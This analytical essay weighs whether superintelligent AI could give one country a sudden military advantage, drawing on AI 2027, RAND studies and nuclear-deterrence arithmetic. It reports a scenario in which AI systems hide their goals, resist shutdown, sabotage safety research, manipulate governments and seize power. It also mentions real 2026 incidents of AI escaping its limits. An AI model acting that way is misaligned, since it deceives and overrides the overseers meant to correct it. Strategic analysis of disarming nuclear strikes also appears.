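*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. The last column of the table compares OpenBrain's progress on algorithms with what it would have achieved without AI.

| Date in the scenario | System | Size of the AI workforce | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Assistants to human staff | 1.5 times |
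| January 2027 | Agent-2 | A team for every researcher | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Equal to 50,000 of the best programmers, each sped up 30-fold | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, better trained | 250,000 copies | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 copies thinking 50 times faster than people | 50 times |

AI 2027 allows for the shortage of chips more explicitly than Aschenbrenner does. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 1.5 million top programmers, but its research speeds up only fourfold because programming was only one of its bottlenecks. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and its copies get through a year of thinking every week, but much of their effort goes into working around the limited computing power for experiments. The scenario still reaches superintelligence in December.

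In *AI 2027*, small gaps between countries become large ones as AI speeds up research. China is two months behind the United States in August 2027. By then the US company OpenBrain is doing algorithmic research 25 times faster than it would without AI, so two months are worth about four years at the ordinary pace. Defense officials seriously consider whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenseless. In the ending with no slowdown, AI-run industrial zones build new weapons during 2028, and by 2029 the United States and China both have many insect-sized drones and missile interceptors.

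AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. When the scenario was published, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. They have since moved their dates both earlier and later. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. By November, they calculated that, if METR was right, AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

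Their revisions to the mechanism are more relevant to military power, though none of the changes concerns how fast weapons would follow advances in AI. The August model accounts for the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm, which makes the fastest intelligence explosions less likely. One author, Brendan Halstead, also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would stretch the step from automated coding to expert-level AI to at least six months. Lifland instead revised toward faster progress, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips. AI 2027 had predicted that China would merge its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, but the authors found no sign of this.

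### How much faster thinking shortens a project

Both works need research speed to be the main limit on military technology, ahead of experiments, materials and testing. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and that AI makes the thinking *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

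1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, and half of that time is spent on thinking. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, those five years shrink to six months. The other five years remain, so the project takes 5.5 years, about 1.8 times as fast as before. If thinking takes up nine of the ten years, those nine years shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 1.9 years, about 5.3 times as fast.

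| Share of time spent on thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |

For a two-year lead to match the technology gap in the Gulf War, military technology would have to advance at least ten times faster than it does now. If building and testing take up half of development time and don't speed up, faster thinking can at most double the pace. Even if thinking takes up 90% of the time, it would have to become instantaneous to make development ten times faster.

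Aschenbrenner would reject the assumption that everything else takes as long as before. Colleagues at AI companies told him that most projects could use a third to a tenth of the computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments, which a superhuman researcher might do routinely. If AI also cut building and testing in the first example from five years to one, the project would take 1.5 years, and the speedup would be 6.7-fold instead of 1.8-fold. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how many tests a very intelligent designer could skip.

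Most AI research may be possible entirely on computers. Experiments on small models often predict how large ones will behave, and they require no construction. A new missile has to be test-flown, often more than once, and its makers need a factory, materials and people who can use it. Aschenbrenner himself lists physical testing, which he calls fundamentally slower than simulation, among the reasons robots might take a few extra years. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence's inventions still have to go through the US Food and Drug Administration's slow approval process, though they get through it faster than any before them.

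*AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If AI makes the algorithmic half ten times as fast, total progress becomes 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5). Speeding up half of a weapons project by the same amount makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. The results differ because better algorithms can make up for a lack of chips, so the two contributions add. In the weapons project, testers have to wait for a design and designers for test results, so the slower part limits the speed of the whole project. Most military hardware seems closer to the weapons project, while software, including the kind used for hacking, is closer to the AI case.

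### AI as a technology, an instrument or an actor

The two groups also mean different things by AI. Defense analysts usually treat it as a technology that improves a country's existing forces, for example by finding targets sooner or keeping a drone on course when the enemy jams its radio. How fast it changes military power then depends on how fast armed forces adopt it.

*Situational Awareness* treats superintelligence as a tool of the state, which democracies can use to win and a dictator can use to command a robotic army that never rebels. Yet Aschenbrenner, who spent a year on technical safety research at OpenAI, says controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved problem. Developers steer current systems largely by having people rate their behavior, and people can't rate behavior they don't understand. He is optimistic that the problem can be solved and thinks superintelligence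 with the wrong aims is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, wars and permanent dictatorship.

These positions are compatible only if the leader has time to spare. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be about two years ahead, partly so that it can pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to work on safety, which would use up a quarter of the lead. A government that decided not to pause might not control the weapon it was relying on.

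*AI 2027* treats AI systems as actors with aims of their own. Training rewards Agent-4 for success but only inconsistently for honesty, and Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve those aims instead of OpenBrain's. Later in the scenario, Agent-5 warns American commanders about terrifying Chinese weapons, while its Chinese counterpart gives the same warning in Beijing. Both countries give their AIs more authority. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a supposed peace treaty that divides power between themselves, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone. Neither government ever has a decisive strategic advantage, although each believes for a while that it is about to get one.

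RAND analysts take the possibility of AI as an actor seriously enough to plan for it. In February 2025, Mitre and Predd listed five problems that AGI could create for national security:

1. Sudden wonder weapons.
2. Systemic shifts in power between countries.
3. Nonexperts who can make weapons of mass destruction.
4. Artificial entities with agency.
5. Instability as countries race to build AGI.

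Only the fourth treats AI as a party in its own right. Fearon, who argues for gradual change, says he has no considered view on that possibility. The thousands of policy decisions he describes slow down a government that wants to use an AI, but his argument applies much less to an AI pursuing its own plans.

An AI that acts for itself does not need a defense ministry to write requirements, hold a procurement competition and retrain officers. It also has less to achieve than a conquering state, because it doesn't have to govern a hostile population and may not have to defeat an army if it can prevent people from switching it off. If such an AI is possible, slow military adoption is a weaker reason to expect gradual change than it appears in most defense forecasts.

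An AI acting alone would still face delays, because it has no factories or soldiers and must get them by persuasion, payment, theft or force. In AI 2027, Agent-5 considers an open coup in late 2027 but decides against it because people could probably still shut it down. It works through existing institutions instead, and the takeover comes two and a half years later. The armed forces still adopt AI in a fairly conventional sense, in that they buy it, connect it to their weapons and let it plan production. But the AI also lobbies for its own adoption and persuades officials to waive the rules that normally slow adoption down. According to AI 2027, the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems to overestimate what a lobbyist could achieve, given how much authority two rival governments have to surrender in a few months.

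In 2026, AI systems escaped their limits and acted against real computers. These incidents are relevant to this dispute because no government had to adopt the systems first. They are good evidence that an AI can do things its operators never intended and that the barriers around it can fail. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents.

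An AI may break a rule simply because that is the quickest way to finish its current task. In AI 2027, Agent-4 has an aim that outlasts any task, conceals it for months, and holds back the safety research that might expose it. A single break-out does not show that kind of strategy. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that AI is an obedient instrument than for the idea that it will seek power.

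People found out about these incidents, but in the AI 2027 scenario people find out about Agent-4 too. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and China is two months behind, so a committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using it.

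## The case for gradual change even if AGI arrives

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expect sudden military change partly because they expect AGI soon and superintelligence shortly after. Some people who expect gradual change think both will come much later, but the gradual view doesn't depend on that. Two recent works allow for very capable AI and still conclude that its first owner would have trouble dominating a serious opponent. One is Weisiger's essay, which assumes that AGI exists. The other is a RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). Two of its seven authors, Mueller and Frelinger, also wrote the strategy for getting through the arrival of AGI.

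The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense.

### Quantity against quality

For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons, such as the F-35 fighter at roughly $80 million each. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an article about the RAND study, AI undermines this policy by removing the pilot. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

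Burdette and colleagues use the Lanchester square law, which Frederick Lanchester formulated during the First World War, to work out how much the extra numbers add to a force's power. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that doubling a force's size once doubled its power, but with machine guns and artillery, doing so quadrupled it. The larger force fires twice as many shots, and the enemy has to spread its fire over twice as many targets.

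Suppose J jets fight D drones. Each jet destroys q drones an hour, and each drone destroys k jets an hour. The losses are then

dD/dt = −qJ and dJ/dt = −kD

Multiplying the first equation by kD and the second by qJ gives −qkJD in both cases. So qJ² and kD² shrink at the same rate, and the difference between them stays constant. Each side's strength is its individual effectiveness times the square of its numbers, and when the weaker side is gone, the stronger side has strength equal to that difference left.

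In the RAND example, 300 advanced jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, fight 950 drones. Under the square law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win with a strength of 92,500 left, or about 304 aircraft (√92,500), having lost only about two aircraft per jet. ScienceBlog describes each jet as killing nine aircraft for every one it loses, but that can't be right, because 300 such jets would destroy 2,700 drones, more than the 950 in the example.

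The first row of this table is the RAND example, and the others vary its numbers.

| Jets | Lethality of each jet | Drones | Jets' strength | Drones' strength | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 | 950 | 810,000 | 902,500 | 304 drones |
| 300 | 9 | 850 | 810,000 | 722,500 | 99 jets |
| 300 | 50 | 950 | 4,500,000 | 902,500 | 268 jets |
| 100 | 50 | 950 | 500,000 | 902,500 | 634 drones |

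The drones' victory is narrow. The jets would win if there were 100 fewer drones, or if the jets were slightly more than ten times as lethal. The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had about that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND researchers suggest that this is about as large a quality advantage as anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent. But human engineers achieved it, so it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could design.

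The argument from cost is stronger. If each jet cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 jets. With equal budgets, the drone side could buy 4.7 times as many aircraft, so each jet would have to be more than 22 times (4.7²) as lethal as a drone for the jets to win.

The square law also makes two strong assumptions, that neither side gets reinforcements and that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) explains that the square law applies to direct fire, while linear laws apply to hand-to-hand fighting and indirect fire. Under a linear law, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The jets' strength would then be 2,700 against 950, and about 194 jets would survive. Real battles are also far less predictable than either law implies.

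Weapons range can matter more than numbers. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies a critical range for the defenders' weapons in simulated fights between swarms. When the weapons' range was shorter than this, the attackers fought as if they were 10 to 100 times as numerous. The result comes from a single scenario, but it shows how a large fleet could be nearly useless against an enemy it can't reach.

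To benefit from large numbers of cheap aircraft, the US military would have to accept losing many of them and stop adding expensive features to each one. Building that many aircraft also takes factories and time, which favors the gradual view. But the square law would favor the abrupt view if the leader had an *industrial explosion*, a rapid rise in production caused by AI and robots building more factories and robots. The leader could then have better aircraft and more of them.

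### Hiding, command and hacking

AI helps an army find its enemy by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and radar returns faster than human analysts can. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) describes how generative AI also deceives enemy machines by imitating radio messages and creating false radar, heat and sound signatures. This deception counts against some people's conclusion that there will soon be nowhere to hide.

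The RAND researchers expect hiders to do well for this reason. They adopt the idea of "fog of war machines", which a 2019 article in War on the Rocks described as automated planners of deception. This software would coordinate decoys, move troops while no satellite was overhead and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. Armed forces would have to practice deception all the time, whereas past successes often depended on talented amateurs. China has begun to do so. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that its army teaches troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to an opponent's AI.

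One of the study's arguments for hiding is that combining data from many sensors into a single picture is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because computers find good approximate solutions to many NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, and the hider's own planning may be just as hard. A better argument is that even a superintelligence can't analyze information it doesn't have. The leader could respond by building more sensors, but that would again require physical production.

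According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers expect militaries to keep using "mission command", in which senior leaders set goals and local units decide how to reach them. They don't expect a brilliant AI to direct everything from headquarters, or swarms to make all their own decisions. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't, and more intelligence at both levels doesn't close that gap, especially when the enemy is jamming communications. A force that already trusts its junior leaders would therefore have less to reorganize.

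According to the study, AI could help defenders in cyber conflict by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone installs the software. But an attacker who took over the defender's AI might gain access to the whole network.

In two of these competitions, then, AI could help the side that is trying not to lose, and in command it helps both. The study's comparisons give good reason to doubt that AI automatically favors the attacker. But they mostly involve sides that both have advanced AI, so they are weaker evidence about a war in which only one side has superintelligence. They also concern the kind of war that would result more than how soon it would come.

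### What a perfect general could not do

Weisiger separates two possible advantages of AGI, better decisions and faster ones. Better decisions help less than one might think because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several options so that nobody can exploit a pattern.

Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and a defender has one reserve force to place. The attack succeeds 90% of the time where the reserve is absent and 10% of the time where it is present. If the defender chooses the location by coin toss and hides the result, the attack succeeds half the time (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%), however intelligent the attacker is.

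Suppose better weapons let the attack succeed 60% of the time even against the reserve. The same coin toss now gives the attacker a 75% chance. If better sensors reveal where the reserve is, the chance rises to 90%. Randomizing protects the defender from being outguessed but not from better weapons, and it works only while the defender can hide. Weisiger's first argument therefore depends partly on the outcome of RAND's competition between hiding and finding.

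Losing some battles may also matter little. In a war of 101 independent battles, a side with a 60% chance of winning each would have about a 98% chance of winning most of them. Weisiger's point is stronger for gambles that a country can take only once. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. Had they understood sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have failed. A new military AGI might also have blind spots that an enemy could find and exploit.

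An AGI would also have difficulty attacking prepared defenses. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so defenders spread out under cover, combine different kinds of weapons and give up ground to gain time. An AGI could calculate how to break through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Defenders could use AI too, which would make well-supplied positions even more dangerous to approach.

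Weisiger concedes that the features that make attacks so difficult might disappear if machines fought faster than humans could respond. Drone swarms might overwhelm local defenses, or constant surveillance might leave defenders nowhere to hide. Weisiger's case then rests on countermeasures and supply. Both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and nets, and any system that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other's main target. The attacker has to keep replacing what it loses, so production limits even a force that AGI directs.

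Victory might not bring political control either. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military power. Weisiger doubts that AGI could solve this with propaganda, because even a perfectly worded message cannot persuade people to act against their core interests. People might also resist harder if they suspected that a machine had written the messages.

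### When the opponent falls behind

Most of these arguments assume an opponent of roughly similar ability. Weisiger expects AGI to bring real gains against an advanced military that lacks it, but much larger ones against a military that has not adopted AI at all. People who expect abrupt change think superintelligence would leave every other country as outmatched as a military without AI. How plausible that is depends on how closely rivals can follow the leader.

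There are good reasons to think rivals could closely follow the leader in AI. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy abilities from the publicly released models that underpin the Pentagon's systems, without breaking into the systems themselves. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), Andrew Lohn accepts that AI will give some decisive advantages but expects bottlenecks and countermeasures to limit their number. Lohn also thinks the leader's AI lead may be too small and too brief to produce many.

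A company that kept its best system to itself would make copying harder. During an intelligence explosion, rivals could also be only a short time behind and still have much weaker systems, as China does in *AI 2027*.

The argument that every innovation draws a counter has a similar weakness, because a leader that innovates fast enough can stay ahead of the counters. If a rival needs six months to counter each new weapon, a leader that introduces one every year has an uncountered weapon half the time. A leader that introduces one every two months always has about three, even though the rival eventually counters them all. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, calls the first-mover advantage in AI and hacking "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, but a perishable advantage can still decide a war if the leader uses it in time.

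But the leader would have to deliver those weapons in useful numbers every two months, and a net is easier to make than a drone. The rival's own AI would also speed up its countermeasures.

Proponents of the abrupt view can also object that Weisiger's evidence about genius comes from humans. German commanders in 1940 had limited time and information, and nobody could run thousands of copies of them. The blogger thezvi writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence would help its owner do anything the owner wanted, which would presumably include planning factories and reorganizing an army. Past limits on human commanders may not bind an AI, but the objection doesn't establish how far an AI would exceed them, and missing information would limit a machine as well.

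### Horowitz and Joshi on AGI in war

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology in Biden's Defense Department, doubts that AGI will arrive at a single moment. He discussed the subject with Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a ChinaTalk interview from early in the second Trump administration. Horowitz was a series editor of the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

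Horowitz thinks predictions of sudden military transformation rest on two questionable assumptions. The first is that a country either has AGI or lacks it, and that its power jumps when it acquires it. The second is that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while China puts them to military use sooner. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which improves many activities and spreads slowly through them. When asked what AI test would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon, he said this was the wrong way to think about it.

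The first objection weakens the case for abrupt change less than it seems to, because a smooth but very steep rise could leave rivals as far behind as a single jump would. *AI 2027* describes a rise of this kind, in which each AI system speeds up the development of the next.

This argument counts much more strongly against the idea that China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI. Horowitz says an attack would make sense only if AGI were a finish line, second place were worthless, and the attacker knew what to hit and when. A government with even slight doubts might prefer to wait and try to catch up rather than start a war with a nuclear-armed country.

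Horowitz grants that AGI, if it were like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, might produce materials that make aircraft harder to detect by radar, batteries for directed-energy weapons, or sensors that find submarines. He adds that nobody can know beforehand which of these would come first. A country could therefore wait years for a useful weapon or get an alarming one early.

Joshi focuses more on what happens after the software works. He divides military AI into tools that find things, tools that let machines act with less supervision, and tools that help commanders coordinate. An army may use AI to spot every approaching soldier and still lose because it runs out of weapons to fire. He also expects autonomy to take longer in crowded cities than at sea or on an open front, where nearly everything that moves is a military target.

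Joshi said that Britain's Royal Air Force did not expect a viable autonomous fighter before 2040. Horowitz replied that armed forces probably underestimate how fast AI will improve but may be right about how long they need to design and build an aircraft. An AI that flies better than any human could exist for years before anyone had a suitable aircraft for it.

### AGI before 2030

If AGI arrives in 2029, superintelligence would follow in 2034 based on the median gap of five years in the survey of national security practitioners, but could follow as early as 2030 based on Aschenbrenner's estimate of the gap. The table shows how well Weisiger's arguments hold in a slow case and in a fast one where a single country gets superintelligence first.

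| Weisiger's argument | Superintelligence in 2034, with rivals close behind | Superintelligence in 2030, with one country far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can be unpredictable | Holds | Holds only while they can hide, and doesn't offset better weapons |
| Prepared defenses are costly to break | Mostly holds | Doubtful once large numbers of faster machines exist |
| Every innovation draws a counter | Holds | Fails if new weapons arrive faster than counters |
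| Armed forces must replace their losses | Holds | Holds until an industrial explosion is well under way |
| Victory doesn't guarantee political control | Holds | Holds for governing people, less clearly for forcing a rival to disarm |

In the slow case, nearly all of Weisiger's argument would still hold if AGI arrived early. Armed forces would spend much of the period using equipment they had already ordered. The most likely exception is hacking, which Weisiger names as the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. Even so, no hacker can reliably reach computers that are not connected to a network.

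If AI advances quickly, the argument about countermeasures weakens first, because it depends on how fast a rival responds. The argument about replacement holds longer, because a superintelligence in 2030 would begin with the factories, mines and power stations of 2030, and the leader's rivals would still have their existing forces.

The political argument depends on what the victor wants. Afghanistan and Iraq are good evidence that defeating an army doesn't let a foreign power build a government to its liking. A country that only wanted its rivals to close their AI data centers would need much less cooperation from the population. A robotic army could also make a long occupation easier to sustain, since the occupier would lose fewer of its own soldiers. But the occupier would first have to build robots in large numbers, and it would have to keep replacing them.

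## Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

Even a huge robotic army would be little use against a country that could respond to an invasion by destroying the invader's cities. This makes nuclear weapons the hardest test of a decisive strategic advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another one, but now no country can safely invade North Korea.

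Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which size and strength count most, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the result. Wealth makes little difference, and an economic boom from AGI would not change this. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have little power to coerce it. To avoid this contest over risk, a country would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

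In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two things that superintelligence would have to do to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to raise military power too suddenly for rivals to catch up or interfere, and it would have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from credibly threatening retaliation. Katzke and Futerman take both assumptions from the case for racing made by Aschenbrenner and others, and ask what else would follow from them, without arguing that superintelligence could do either.

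### What an attacker would have to overcome

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Silos are easy to find but hard to destroy, whereas submarines and trucks depend on hiding because they are easy to destroy once found. All these forces need a command network to detect an attack and pass on the order to fire.

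Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs* on whether AI could defeat this arrangement. They think an attacker could try to do so in three ways, by destroying all the victim's weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disabling the victim's command network, or building missile defenses good enough to stop whatever the victim launched. The table summarizes the contest as they described it to 80,000 Hours.

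| Target | What protects it now | What AI might add | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Vast, noisy oceans that block radar | Picking out faint traces in data from many sensors | Decoys, jamming, patrols in protected waters |
| Mobile launchers | Movement and concealment | Much faster analysis of images and intercepted signals | Netting, decoys, faster driving |
| Command network | Duplicate systems, deep bunkers | Better cyberattacks | AI cyberdefense, standing orders to retaliate |
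| Missiles in flight | High speed, large numbers, decoys | Better tracking and cheaper interceptors | More decoys, missiles that maneuver, other means of delivery |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe much the same routes: a "transparent ocean" that would expose submarines, AI that would pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile shield that would leave an adversary unable to strike back. They add "unknown unknowns", meaning weapons nobody can foresee today. They also list weapons that would give only subnuclear dominance, including a cyberweapon that would suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure.

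The cost of a disarming attack has also protected nuclear powers' ability to retaliate. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that none of the attacker's tasks is physically impossible, but that doing them all at the necessary scale has been far too expensive. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors must spend ten times as much to keep up. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the AI leader's costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating engineering and paperwork, while its rival's costs stayed the same.

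The numbers don't quite support this. In Pimpale's illustration, the cost of the interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make it as expensive as the missile. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, so even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. Any further savings would have to come from production and materials. Still, if a first strike had already destroyed most of a rival's arsenal, the leader would only have to pay for enough interceptors to stop the missiles that survived.

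### Fifty launchers

Suppose a country has 50 launchers, and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*⁵⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 50 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% |

If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, there is still a 39% chance that at least one survives. If the defender doubles its launchers to 100, that chance rises to 63%.

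Missile defense makes the attacker's task easier because a launcher must survive the attack and its missile must then get past the interceptors. If each launcher carries one missile, and interceptors stop 90% of the missiles launched, a 1% chance that a launcher survives becomes a 0.1% chance that its missile hits the attacker. The attacker's chance of escaping unharmed rises from 61% to 95%. Submarines are a much harder problem because one may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Interceptors that stopped each warhead 99% of the time would have only a 13% chance of stopping all 200.

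These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the rest, but all 50 may need orders from the same command network. Say the attacker has a 90% chance of silencing the network for long enough to finish destroying the launchers, and otherwise has to rely on the original 61%. The chance of no retaliation is then

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.605 ≈ 96%

An attack on the network that is likely to succeed raises the chance of no retaliation slightly more than making the attack on every launcher ten times as reliable. If the attacker had only a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of no retaliation would be about 0.5% without the attack on the network and about 90% with it. A defender with many well-hidden launchers can therefore still be in danger.

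Nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their commanders. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone. If a backup like these worked half the time, the attacker's 90% chance of preventing any launch through the network would drop to 45%, and its overall chance of success to about 78% (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.605). Fearon adds that a silenced network would probably recover, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network came back.

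Some strategists would object that an attacker doesn't need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics who study deterrence think the loss of even a few cities would make victory meaningless. The US government has long followed a different doctrine, "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. By that standard, AI could matter well before it made a perfect strike possible, at least by making American threats more believable. But a president who would rather lose two cities than twenty might still not start a war in which the US would lose two.

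### Fearon's reply

Fearon begins by comparing arguments about superintelligence to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If someone proposes that AGI could hack a country's nuclear command system, Fearon answers that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. If the next proposal is that AGI could brainwash the people who run the system, he has no answer, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's top five problems by then. If AGI could build a perfect missile shield, he answers that the country could smuggle in small nuclear devices the way traffickers smuggle drugs. He says it "would really be something" if AGI could detect all the smuggling too.

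If AGI may have any power that physics allows, no defense can work. The only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense even for the likely winner, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such powers. This is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited hypotheticals, though it says little about what superintelligence could actually do. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard sketched the chain reaction. Fearon therefore looks for limits that would hold for any machine:

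1. **Physics.** AGI can't break physical laws. It will not, for example, travel faster than light.
2. **Randomization.** AGI can't predict a private coin toss, a limit that Weisiger also relies on.
3. **Complexity and missing information.** Some events depend on so many interactions, most of them invisible, that nobody could gather the data to predict them.
4. **No realistic test.** A disarming strike happens once, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target.
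5. **Other means of delivery.** A country that can no longer rely on missiles can deliver nuclear weapons in some other way.

Physical limits rule out little that an attacker would want to do. Randomization protects launchers only while they stay hidden. Complexity is a better reason to doubt that a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, since a strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and a great deal of hardware working as intended.

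The lack of a test is a more serious obstacle because a smarter AI doesn't remove it. Suppose an AI estimates that each of 50 launchers has a 99.9% chance of being destroyed, but the president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the enemy has fooled the sensors and the true figure is 90%. The chance of destroying all 50 then falls from 95% to 76% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 0.5%). More calculation from the same data would not settle the president's doubt. Winter-Levy points out that cyberattacks have the same problem. An attacker can't try out its malware on the real command network without seeming to start a war, so it has to practice on a model built from incomplete knowledge.

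However, the lack of a test protects the victim only while the attacker's leaders recognize their own uncertainty. They might get used to trusting an AI that had been right about everything else, as both governments do in *AI 2027*.

Russia is already developing another means of delivery, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that missile defenses can't intercept, apparently in part because it worries about American defenses. Fearon also relays a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. This part of the reply assumes that the defender acts before its older forces become vulnerable.

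Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to let a country either disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or shield itself from one. He thinks it could still help a country seize territory that such a rival did not consider vital, and he worries about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, among other cases. Fearon's argument, in Hendrycks and colleagues' terms, counts against a strategic monopoly but allows for some forms of subnuclear dominance.

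Nuclear deterrence also applies mainly to governments. An AI that had escaped human control would have no population to protect, so a threat to destroy cities might not deter it. It would still need data centers and power stations, which gives it a reason to avoid nuclear war. That reason might not last if it could build its own facilities elsewhere.

### Sensors and deception

Fearon draws on RAND's Edward Geist, whose 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* examines whether AI could make a splendid first strike possible. Geist also co-wrote the RAND study of future warfare, which uses his argument about combining data from many sensors. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) separates two parts of the argument.

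Data can be wrong, since a sensor may be faulty or the enemy may have planted a false report. An analyst needs a theory of what is reliable to decide which data to ignore, but any data supporting that theory could also be false.

More data also takes more work to interpret. Many different arrangements of launchers and decoys could produce the same sensor readings. Extra sensors rule some of these out, but the computation needed to fit all the readings together can grow too fast for any computer to finish in time to plan a strike.

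Lin accepts the argument with two qualifications. Such proofs concern the worst case, and an attacker may only face easier ones. Approximate answers may also be good enough, as they are for planning delivery routes. But an attacker that finds 49 of 50 launchers leaves one able to fire, and the defender can try to make the easy cases harder, for instance by adding decoys.

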